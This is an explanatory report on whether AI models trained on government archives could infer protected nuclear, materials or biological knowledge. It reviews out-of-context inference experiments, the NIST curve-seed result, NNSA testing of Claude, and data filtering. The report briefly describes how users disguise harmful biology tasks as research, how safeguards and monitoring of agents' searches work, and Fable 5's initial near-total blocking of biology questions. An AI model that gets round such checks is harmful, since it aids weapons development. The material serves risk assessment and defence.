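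The researchers drew both the training documents and the test questions from distributions that depend on a hidden fact, z. The questions differ in form from the documents, and the prompt contains none of the documents, so a model can answer well only if it learned z during training. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks of this kind and did not let the models write out reasoning before answering.

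| Task | What each training document gives | What the model has to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction between a numbered city and a real one | Which city the number stands for | GPT-3.5 named it 56% of the time |
| Coins | One coin flip | How biased the coin is | Weak when asked directly |
| Functions | One input and its output | The formula | GPT-3.5 wrote most of the simple ones |
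| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed formulas | Which two formulas | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 gave the right values 80% probability on average |

In the locations task, the researchers replaced "Paris" with "City 50337". One training document gave the city's distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, which puts it somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. Another gave its distance from Santiago, and a third said it is north of Kinshasa. A person with a globe could combine a few of these facts to place the city in northern France, but no single document identifies it.

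For each of five hidden cities, the researchers wrote about 1,000 distinct facts in five phrasings, which gave the model 5,045 documents per city. Every real city named in these documents was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so that the model could not just pick a neighbour. The researchers also added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances, so that the model could not match them to figures it had already seen.

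After training the models, the researchers asked them what City 50337 was, what country it was in and what people ate there. Ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 gave the correct city 56% of the time on average. The baseline for this question was how often a model gave the same answer when asked about the other hidden cities. A model that always named one of the five cities, without knowing which number belonged to which city, would score 20%. For the food question, the wrong options were dishes from neighbouring countries, and the models gave the right dish a 57% probability, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options.

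GPT-4 did better on all four tasks the researchers gave it. They left out the functions task because of the cost, and they cautioned that the two models may differ in more than size.

### Where the models failed

The researchers chose famous cities because obscure ones did not work. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. A strong bias from pretraining outweighed the new evidence. A model trained on a technical archive could make the same mistake whenever the true answer is less well known than a similar wrong one.

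The models were also poor at combining two things they had inferred. In the functions task, Treutlein and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 several formulas through examples and then asked it to combine them. It beat the baseline by only 6% when applying one formula after another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting two. The mosaic effect would often require this kind of combination.

A model may also have learned more than it can state. In the coin task, researchers trained half of the GPT-3.5 copies on coins with a 70% bias and half on coins with an 80% bias. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. When asked which bias its coin had, every copy preferred 80%, including those trained on 70%, so a single copy's answer would have revealed nothing. But the copies trained on 80% preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use that difference to sort 22 of 24 copies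 correctly.

For comparison, the researchers put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, again without letting it write out its reasoning. It did no better than the baseline on the cities. This suggests that the fine-tuned models worked out the hidden city gradually during training, rather than recalling distances and combining them when asked.

### Later and larger tests

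In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), Imran, Lamb and Atkinson later tested a related kind of inference, in which the evidence is split between the training data and the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, including one named Pangolin that always answers in German. They then gave the model a conversation in which it had apparently been answering in German, and asked its name. It answered "Pangolin" more often than any other name, and more often than it did without the German conversation. Copies not trained on the descriptions could not do this.

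The test resembles a realistic use of an archive, in which someone has an observation and a model explains it using something it learned in training. But GPT-4o succeeded with only one chatbot in three. For a chatbot whose words all began with vowels, seeing examples made GPT-4o less likely to give the correct name.

Models can also learn surprisingly broad things from narrow training. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several such results by Betley and colleagues. A model trained on insecure code could describe the code it wrote as insecure. Another, trained on nineteenth-century bird names, began to behave in general as though it were living in that century.

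Results are much more discouraging when models must join chains of separate facts unaided. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on facts about invented people. A model might learn that Jennifer's instructor is Robert and, elsewhere, who Robert's teacher is. The researchers then asked for the teacher of Jennifer's instructor and required an immediate answer.

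The models learned to do this, but only after seeing many worked questions of the same length about other combinations. In the larger of two datasets, where each person had 20 kinds of relationship, two-step questions needed about 20,000 examples, three-step questions needed 200,000, and four-step questions needed 2 million. Accuracy on four-step questions rose abruptly, from 6.3% with 1 million examples to 100% with 2 million.

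The number of possible combinations explains most of this growth. With 20 kinds of relationship, there are 400 two-step routes from each person, 8,000 three-step routes and 160,000 four-step routes. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relationship in each of the first two steps, the models learned to answer four-step questions from the original 20,000 examples. Teaching shorter questions first also reduced the data needed but did not eliminate the growth.

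An archive contains the individual facts but relatively few worked examples of joining them, because the people who wrote the separate reports never joined them. Results from 2025 on small models might not hold for bigger ones, but *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models of up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The test prompt contained all the facts, as three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and the question asked for a year directly. No model reliably beat guessing, which is right a third of the time. A slight ability began to emerge in the largest runs, but most of it vanished when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

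A difference between the tasks may explain why these results seem to contradict the 56% success rate on hidden cities. In the city task, thousands of documents all pointed to the same hidden fact, so training could gradually store the answer itself. In the tests of chained facts, each document stated something different, and the model had to connect them when asked. A secret hinted at in hundreds of reports is more like the hidden city. The invented case depends on one statement in each of three documents, as a chain does, so a model is less likely to infer that secret from training alone.

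### Why a hidden city is easier than a technical secret

Before the experiment, GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris, including its location, country and food, so it only had to infer which city the number stood for. An unpublished technical result, however, may not be named or described anywhere in the model's earlier training data. The functions task partly answers this objection, since GPT-3.5 could also learn formulas with arbitrary constants, such as x + 883. But it had already learned addition and only had to infer the constant.

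Real archives are also much messier than the training data in these experiments, where every document about Paris used the label "City 50337". In an archive, one laboratory may use a material's trade name, another a project code, and a third only a description. The mixture task came closest to this problem because its formulas had no labels, and the models did poorly on it. The fine-tuning sets also contained only relevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought inference might be harder with the varied and mostly irrelevant text of pretraining, but noted that the variety could also help.

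The trained models' predictions of distances to new faraway cities were wrong by 283 kilometres on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish Paris from Tokyo, but a useful technical answer usually has to be more exact, and an error of the same relative size in an engineering quantity might make the answer worthless.

For these reasons, the researchers concluded in 2024 that models at the time were unlikely to infer unstated facts in situations that mattered for safety. That was reasonable for GPT-4, but today's models are far stronger and have been trained on much more scientific text. This knowledge could help them fill gaps between technical documents, much as GPT-3.5 used its knowledge of geography. The toy experiments show that a model can learn something no training document states, but they can't be used to estimate how often this would happen with an archive.

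### Joining the facts while working

All the failures to join facts so far came from models that had to answer immediately. The problem is much easier for a model that can write out its reasoning. If asked who taught Jennifer's instructor, it can first write "Robert" and then recall who taught Robert. Each step requires only one fact, so the model doesn't need training examples for every combination of facts.

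Even without access to the archive, a model that has memorised two facts separately can recall them one after the other and combine them in writing, so its inability to combine them without writing out the steps protects very little. A developer who tests an archive-trained model by demanding immediate answers could easily underestimate what it can infer.

An agent can infer more by searching for documents as it works. In the invented case, it might read the accident summary, search for the alloy's uses to explain why the building had it, and then look for a furnace that could take a part of the right size. It can use each document to choose its next search, so it does not have to compare the trillions of possible pairs of records. The agent needs access to the archive but no training on it, so keeping public records out of a training corpus does not stop a model from combining them later.

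Models still make mistakes with long collections of documents. *REFACT* (2026) says it is still difficult to get models to base each step of their reasoning on the supplied text, especially when the relevant evidence is hard to find. An agent may overlook a crucial sentence or fill the gap with something plausible. But it can reread the documents and check its conclusion against them, which a model relying on training alone cannot do.

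When a model searches an archive and reasons in writing, the people guarding the archive can monitor its search queries, the documents it opens and its written reasoning. The reasoning may not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer, but a log showing that a user's agent opened those three documents within ten minutes would still be informative.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026, an Anthropic model recovered a piece of US government history that nobody had written down. It concerned a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects used in much of the web's encryption and many of its digital signatures. The US standards agency, NIST, published the curves in 2000, each with a 160-bit string called a "seed". Anyone could run the seed through a standard scrambling function, called a hash, to obtain one of the numbers that define the curve.

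The seeds came from the National Security Agency, which did not explain how it had chosen them. Some people suspected that the agency had searched for seeds that gave it a secret way to break the encryption. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best available story, that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds from a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas no longer remembered the sentence, and he died in 2023. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the sentence, or triple that if the winner gave the money to charity.

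*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude how the seeds were made, without mentioning the joke sentence. The model found the answer in less than half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, not from a sentence. Someone had started the generator from the computer's clock, taken its output 20 bytes at a time, and rejected any seed that did not give a suitable curve. The seed of the most widely used curve, P-256, comes from a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

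Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing an independent version of the procedure and using it to reproduce the published seeds. The method left its user at most about 30 bits of freedom, even if the agency could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, whereas one hypothetical way of planting a weakness would have needed 70. The Internet Security Research Group, the charity that received the prize, welcomed the result. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) calls it reassuring for web security.

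No document stated the answer, and the only recollection people had to go on was wrong. The evidence was in the seeds, which had been public for 26 years. An official clearing them for release would have seen only random-looking digits. The old nuclear test films were similar in that they yielded new measurements decades later, when better methods were applied to them.

This answer could be checked exactly, so the result does not show that a model could recover every government secret this way. Trying every second of 1997 and 1998 as a starting point, about 63 million in all, and taking 7,000 seeds from each gives about 440 billion candidates, or roughly 2^39. There are 2^160 possible seeds, so the chance that any candidate would match a particular published one by accident is about 1 in 2^121. A single match therefore practically proves the method, and a model can try many wrong ideas and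 still finish with an answer that everyone accepts.

Most inferences from an archive can't be checked this way. If a model concludes that a building was used to make a certain component, there is no published number to compare with the guess. Even for the seeds, which could be checked, the procedure yields about twice as many acceptable ones as NIST published, and Valsorda could find no good explanation for why the others are missing.

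### Did the archive supply the answer?

In the test with invented companies, readers often gave the right answer by luck. A capable model can also be right without the archive by reasoning from general physics and chemistry. The seeds show how much a strong model can do with public numbers and general knowledge. An investigator who saw only the correct answer could easily have blamed a leaked document.

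Researchers can measure the archive's contribution by comparing a copy of the model trained with the archive to a copy trained without it. If the first is right 60% of the time and the second 55%, the archive accounts for about five percentage points. The other 55 come from other training data, general reasoning or luck. Imran and colleagues made a small version of this comparison between models trained on the chatbot descriptions and models that were not.

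The same idea can measure the mosaic effect itself. Take a secret that depends on two documents, A and B. The developer trains four copies: one with neither document, one with only A, one with only B, and one with both. Writing p for the share of correct answers, the effect of combining the documents is:

M = p(A and B) − p(A) − p(B) + p(neither)

| Training documents | Correct answers (invented figures) |
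|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| A only | 24% |
| B only | 22% |
| Both | 60% |

Here M is 60 − 24 − 22 + 20, or 34 percentage points. Document A alone adds four points and document B alone adds two, so each would seem nearly harmless if read separately. In the xor example, where the secret is perfectly split, guessing gives 50% in the first three rows and a model that combines the documents gets 100%, so M is 50 points.

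The copy trained without the archive should train on an equal amount of other scientific text instead, or it may do worse because it has learned less science. Results vary by chance from copy to copy, which is why Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned ten for the city task. Both copies should be allowed to write out their reasoning and use the same tools, since testing only their immediate answers could miss most of what they can do.

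Cost is the main obstacle to comparing models trained with and without the archive. Pretraining a large model twice to settle one question is rarely practical, and nobody could train four copies for every suspicious pair of documents, one for each combination of including or omitting them. A developer can instead start from one finished model and continue training two copies, only one of them on the archive. This is much cheaper and suits an archive that arrives late in training. But if the original model was already trained on some of the same reports from the public web, both copies will have been exposed to part of the archive. Using smaller models also costs less, but since memorisation increases with size, tests on them may understate what the full model would reveal.

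Another option is to plant invented facts in the records and see whether a model can piece them together. A correct answer would be much easier to interpret, because the model could not have derived it from general science or found it elsewhere. But real secrets follow the laws of physics, so a model can use its scientific knowledge to help infer them. A test with invented facts would miss cases in which the archive supplies part of the answer and general science supplies the rest.

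If a copy of the model trained with the archive and a copy trained without it answer correctly at the same rate, the archive was not the source. The model can still reveal information the state wants to protect, and withdrawing the records would not prevent that.

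## Which nuclear, materials and biological knowledge is exposed, and what do tests show?

The harm a leaked fact could do depends on what else a person would need to use it. For a nuclear weapon, the scarcest requirement is nuclear material. In materials science it is often experience in making something reliably, and in biology it is laboratory skill and judgement. The US government has tested AI models for nuclear knowledge but kept the results secret, whereas companies and researchers have published many tests for biology. There appears to be no public test of leakage for materials science.

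### Nuclear knowledge

Basic nuclear physics, reactor science and much of the history of the weapons programmes are public. Much about how civil nuclear plants operate is also public, because the industry has long been open about safety. The Restricted Data rules protect detailed weapon designs and much of what is known about producing weapon material. Other rules limit what sites may disclose about their security.

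In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, held workshops with nuclear security experts on how AI might affect their field. The experts considered the theft of high-quality nuclear material and the sabotage of a nuclear facility the most serious outcomes. According to the Forum's *Research Update* (2026), an attacker's main obstacle is getting that material, rather than learning hazardous facts. This fits the Livermore experiment, in which physicists produced a design on paper but would still have needed an expensive plant to make the plutonium.

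Information still matters because the guards and barriers around the material depend partly on attackers not knowing how a site protects it. The experts thought AI might combine scattered public data about a facility's operations, layout and suppliers to reach conclusions that once required an expert. The sensitive part of a government archive may therefore be dull reports about buildings and operations rather than weapon physics. The furnace catalogue and the accident summary in the invented case are both documents of this kind.

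The Frontier Model Forum suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may be more useful than focusing on what models can do. Its members are AI developers with an interest in that conclusion, although the nuclear experts seem to have argued for it themselves. The workshops left out weapon design because assessing it would have required classified information, so the Forum's work provides evidence about theft and sabotage but not about whether models contain weapon design knowledge. A government that already produces its own nuclear material would have more use for design information than a terrorist group.

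### The NNSA's tests of Claude

Only people with access to classified information can check a model's answers about weapon design, so Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, arranged for the NNSA to test them. Axios reported in November 2024 that the agency had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April to see whether people could misuse it to develop weapons (*Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*). The NNSA then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme that was to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

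The public knows which models the NNSA tested first, roughly when, and in what kind of setting. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, although it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. Without the questions, the answers or a score, outsiders cannot tell whether the testers obtained anything sensitive.

After about a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, officials wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it, and the company used it to build an automatic classifier for Claude's conversations. Anthropic has published accuracy figures for the classifier, but these measure how well it recognises worrying conversations, not whether Claude knows any secrets.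 A cautious company might have built the classifier even if the testers had found nothing, so its existence is at most a hint that they found something.

Developers' system cards, which report on a model's abilities and risks, add little. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it ran no tests for nuclear risks itself and that the NNSA shared only high-level metrics and guidance with it. OpenAI ran its own tests on unclassified information. In its December 2024 card for o1, it concluded that the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon, but added that it could not properly assess some of the steps without classified data.

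The more recent cards focus on risks other than nuclear ones. In September 2026, Anthropic summarised the catastrophic risks of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model under two headings, one for chemical and biological weapons and one for autonomous AI, and reported no nuclear result under either.

The arrangement with the NNSA also depends on good relations between Anthropic and the government. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, and President Trump responded with a directive against the company. The Energy Department then began "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", an NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*.

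### Can a model reveal a secret it never read?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts the value of these precautions. The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* summarises her argument that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Khlaaf calls Anthropic's promise "security theater".

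Her argument is a good reason to be careful about reassuring test results. If testers ask a model for secrets and get none, the model may have strong safeguards, or it may lack the information. These possibilities call for different policies. For instance, better training data would make the model dangerous if it had only lacked information, but would matter less if its safeguards were strong.

According to the mosaic argument, a model doesn't need to have read a secret to reveal it. The Livermore physicists worked from open literature, and their result is still classified almost sixty years later. John Aristotle Phillips also used public information for his student paper, yet the government classified the paper and made it illegal to distribute, according to Zhang and Henderson. If people can produce Restricted Data without having seen any, a sufficiently capable model presumably can too.

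A developer that trains only on public documents could still train on secrets without knowing it. Energy Department audits found that agencies had released some Restricted Data by mistake.

These replies show only that a leak is possible. The published experiments on inferring unstated facts used cities, coin flips and invented people, and the models often failed. Whether a model could infer a secret probably depends largely on the kind of secret. Anyone who reasons well enough can work out a principle that follows from ordinary physics, so Khlaaf's objection is weak there. But if a number came from a classified experiment and nobody can calculate it accurately, a model that never saw it can only guess, so she is probably right about secrets of that kind.

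Her objection also applies much less to models that the government trains on its own records. The February plan for the historic nuclear archive would have put classified results into a system built for AI, and a model trained on the archive would have had access to the secrets. Khlaaf does see risks from AI in this field, and *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) discusses those that generative AI poses to nuclear safety, security and nonproliferation.

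### Materials knowledge

A materials database lists substances and their properties, such as strength, melting point and resistance to corrosion. A process record describes how someone made a part: the temperatures, the timing, the impurities and what went wrong. Either may leave out what the material or part is for. A model that predicts how materials age can help a battery engineer who needs to know how a material will behave after years of chemical stress, or a weapon engineer who needs to know how a component will behave after decades in storage.

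The Department of Energy's plans for the Genesis Mission show how similar the two kinds of work are. Under "Designing Materials with Predictable Functionality", researchers would build AI systems that repeatedly predict how a material will behave, make the material, measure it and learn from the result. The stated uses include batteries, energy systems and structural materials. The ultimate goal is inverse design, in which a user specifies properties and the system proposes a material that has them.

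A separate challenge, on materials for "Strategic Deterrence", describes nearly the same loop for the nuclear arsenal. Simulations screen the candidates, robotic laboratories test them, and the results guide the next experiments. The work includes finding new ways to purify plutonium. The department expects this system to serve as a model for civilian manufacturing in energy, chemicals and aerospace, but the methods could move from civilian industry to weapons work just as easily.

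The overlap extends to manufacturing. The department names large metal castings and forgings as a bottleneck in designing weapons, and ordinary heavy industry makes those too. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle it had developed with AI, supercomputers and additive manufacturing (3D printing). The agency said this combination had sharply reduced the time from design to flight test and cut the cost.

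Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law & AI, who used to work at Livermore, told Scientific American that much of the science the Energy Department wants to speed up is dual use (*Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*). Work on particle accelerators or advanced factories, he said, is "all going to have other applications". He suggested spending some of the programme's resources on countermeasures and cybersecurity. In the same article, Herbert Lin of Stanford University said there was "no doubt" something interesting in the department's old test data that nobody had found. He also warned against treating AI as an oracle that can tell people the truth.

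Most materials science is open. The government protects materials research that falls under Restricted Data, and export controls limit the sharing of technical data on certain materials and processes. Companies also keep their own production methods secret, and some of the department's industrial data comes from company facilities. Withholding individual values may not protect them, though. Suppose an alloy's strength rises steadily as a manufacturer adds more of one metal:

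| Share of the added metal | Strength (invented units) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100 |
| 20% | 120 |
| 30% | withheld |
| 40% | 160 |
| 50% | 180 |

Anyone can draw a line through the four public values and estimate that the fifth is 140. Withholding the fifth value keeps a secret only if the alloy behaves unexpectedly at 30%, for example because its crystal structure changes. A materials model makes estimates like this for many properties of many substances at once. With inverse design, the user specifies the desired properties and the model suggests materials, so the user doesn't have to know which alloy to ask about.

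Making a material also takes more than knowing that it exists. The NNSA knew exactly what it wanted when it set out to make Fogbank again, and still had great difficulty. Process records are probably more sensitive than property tables because they describe the part of the work that is hardest to repeat. However, they cannot supply the equipment or the skills that nobody wrote down.

There appears to be no public test of whether a materials model reveals protected knowledge. An official test would compare the model's predictions with the protected values, which only cleared staff have. Outsiders could run a substitute by treating some public measurements as secret, removing them from the training data, and checking how closely the model predicts them. Materials scientists already run very similar checks to measure a model's accuracy. A high score means that the model is accurate, and also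 that it could reveal protected values of the same kind.

### Biological knowledge and the novice trial

Biology has no equivalent of the born-secret rule. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security, and scientists have published most of what they know about dangerous diseases. The government does classify some defence work and restricts access to people's genomes and health records to protect their privacy. It also licenses the laboratories that keep the most dangerous organisms, but the licences mainly control the organisms, not publications about them.

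Dangerous and beneficial research also look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated users can disguise a harmful task as ordinary research. Anthropic first released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it could not easily tell dangerous research from beneficial research.

If the information is mostly open and the materials are comparatively cheap, much of the remaining barrier is skill. The best public evidence on whether AI can replace that skill is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled a virology project. Some could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the others had only ordinary internet sources.

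Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI and internet groups in how many participants completed the core set of tasks. Only four or five people in each group did so, or 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced their chances or considerably improved them.

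The trial does rule out a very large effect. If about 7% of unaided novices succeed, a trial with about 76 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if AI raises the success rate to around 22%, so a doubling of the rate could easily have gone unnoticed. The models were also much weaker than those available now, and none of the participants was an expert. In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. People who already have laboratory skills may gain more from a model than novices, because they can act on its advice and recognise its mistakes.

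### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed evaluations of newer models, using two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

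The company now treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, as a precaution, but has placed each of them below CB-2:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Anthropic's reasoning on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Not reached, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Modest gains, with weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses |
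| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but a poor judge of novelty |

Staying below CB-2 does not make a model harmless. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic ran many of its tests of Mythos 5.1 on a version it had not trained to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The model scored 0.58 on a set of difficult virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.221. It also narrowly passed Anthropic's threshold for a notable result on two long virology planning tasks.

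Specialists who worked with the model were less impressed. They rated its usefulness on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple search) to 4 (insights that only a world-leading expert could offer), and none of them gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third chemist gave it 0.

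Reviewers found that the model sometimes got the scale of things wrong, presented guesses as figures, and was too optimistic until challenged. People who knew the subject tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward.

But a defensive exercise suggested that the gap between specialists and other biologists is shrinking. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an invented disease. Only two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell which teams had the specialists, and the best team without one outscored a specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine people who gave an opinion said they could not have completed the task without the model.

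Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports broadly similar results. By November the numbers had risen again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the new card's results from another team exercise, in which graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Still, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The publicly available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so its weights hold the same knowledge.

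Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. But he wanted Anthropic to say what result would have changed its conclusion, and he doubted the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the earlier Mythos 5.1 decision, found that the decision depended mostly on people observing weak judgement and poor original ideas in their sessions with the model. Such observations are hard to turn into a fixed standard, so a different panel might place the threshold elsewhere.

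These models have stayed below CB-2 because they struggle to judge what will work in practice. They already know the published literature very well, so training them on more journal articles would probably add little. A government archive's laboratory notebooks and production records could improve their judgement, but no published experiment has tested whether training on such records would do so.

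### Models trained on sequences

These evaluations concern models that learn mainly from language. Biologists also use sequence models, which are trained on the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. A sequence model learns which patterns occur in nature and can predict how a change might affect a molecule, or propose a new molecule. It may find patterns that nobody has described, whereas a text model learns about a protein mostly from what people have written. Unlike a text model, it cannot explain a laboratory method or plan a project.

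Different federal records are suited to each. Text models can learn from the technical reports and abstracts on OSTI's site, the medical literature that the National Library of Medicine indexes, and, in a secure setting, the veterans' clinical notes. For sequences, the Department of Energy lists these holdings:

- The Department of Health and Human Services is the hub for some of the most comprehensive collections of DNA, RNA and protein data.
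- The Department of Energy has genomes from microbes, plants and environmental samples.
- The Department of Agriculture has plant, animal and microbial datasets that span decades.
- The Department of War, as the government now calls the Defense Department, has molecular data from microbes and environmental samples.

The Genesis plan is to combine such data with cell, image and clinical records on "one secure, integrated platform", and to use automated laboratories to fill the gaps. The main American database of DNA sequences is already public and exchanges its contents with partners in Europe and Japan, so keeping its records off the new platform would not make them secret. Measurements of what each sequence does may be the more sensitive additions. A model can learn from a list of a million genetic variants which ones exist, but laboratory results showing which variants work better give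 it a target to optimize for. Some developers leave chosen groups of sequences out of their training data for this reason.

Text models and sequence models are also becoming harder to separate, because a text model can write code, analyse sequences and run a sequence model as a tool. Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, test Claude on designing RNA sequences and compare its results with those of 57 skilled people. They also test whether Claude can predict which altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will still work, and compare its performance with that of models trained on proteins. Reviewing an archive's reports and sequence data separately would therefore miss what a single system could do with both.

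### What the archive added

None of these nuclear or biological tests was designed to measure the effect of training a model on a government archive. Hong and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who did not. Anthropic compares each new model with its predecessors and with human experts, and the NNSA tested finished models.

A trial could isolate the archive's share by adding a third group. One group would use the internet, another an ordinary model, and the third a copy of that model with further training on the archive. Writing p for the share of people who succeed:

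p(archive model) − p(internet) = [p(ordinary model) − p(internet)] + [p(archive model) − p(ordinary model)]

The left side is the total uplift, the first bracket is what AI contributes without the archive, and the second is what the archive adds. Existing trials estimate only the first bracket, or the total for a model trained on a mixture of all kinds of data.

Measuring the second bracket with people would be expensive. If 20% of novices succeeded with the ordinary model and 25% with the archive model, a trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than fourteen times as many as each group in the Hong trial had.

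Questioning the two models directly is much quicker, because both can answer the same thousand questions in an afternoon. It wouldn't show whether a person could act on the answers, but it would at least show whether the archive had supplied them. Arcee AI could make this test possible for Genesis-Science-1 by saving a copy of the model before adding the national laboratories' material, training that copy without the material, and letting the NNSA question both versions before anyone publishes the weights.

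## Does filtering the training data keep knowledge out of a model?

Data filtering, or removing chosen material from a corpus before training a model on it, only partly keeps knowledge out. In experiments, it has made models much worse at the chosen subject while leaving them nearly as good at most others. But someone who has the model's weights and the missing documents can train the knowledge back in, sometimes for less than $100. Filtering also can't remove a secret that isn't in any single document.

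Genesis-Science-1 will depend on filtering more than most models do, because its weights are to be public.

### How a filter works

A pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. Developers therefore use software in stages and start with the cheapest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe one such filter in unusual detail. They removed "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, so that they could test the method without handling anything dangerous. The filter had three steps:

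1. Word list: a language model read about 15,000 papers on the proxy topics and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained. Software searched each document for them and sent it straight to training if it had fewer than two.
2. Classifier: a small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, scored each remaining document for how likely it was to contain proxy knowledge. A classifier can use the surrounding text to tell a medical "virus" from a computer virus, which a word list cannot do.
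3. Threshold: documents that scored above a chosen level left the corpus, and the rest went to training. The researchers set the level at about 1%, so they discarded documents that the classifier considered 98% likely to be harmless.

The word list alone cleared 91.6% of about 410 million web documents, so the classifier had to check only the remaining 8.4%. The whole process added less than 1% to the computation needed to train the model.

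### The arithmetic of rare documents

Even an accurate filter makes a lot of mistakes when sensitive documents are rare. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 1,000 are sensitive, and a filter catches 95% of the sensitive ones but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It removes 950 sensitive documents and misses 50, but it also removes 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 9% of the 10,940 documents removed are sensitive.

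Writing p for the share of documents that are sensitive, r for the share of those that the filter catches, and f for the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags:

share of removals that are right = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

When p is 0.001, harmless documents outnumber sensitive ones by about 1,000 to 1, so even a small f dominates the result. That value of p is not far from the worst result in the Energy Department's audits of declassified files, which was 1,580 affected pages per million.

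A developer can check the flagged documents again before removing them. If the second check is as accurate as the first and the two checks' errors are independent, it keeps all but about 100 of the 9,990 harmless documents. It also lets through about 48 additional sensitive documents.

| Filter (invented figures, a million documents) | Sensitive documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Removals that are right |
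|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Two independent checks | 98 | 100 | 90% |
| One check, but 20% of harmless documents look sensitive | 50 | 199,800 | 0.5% |

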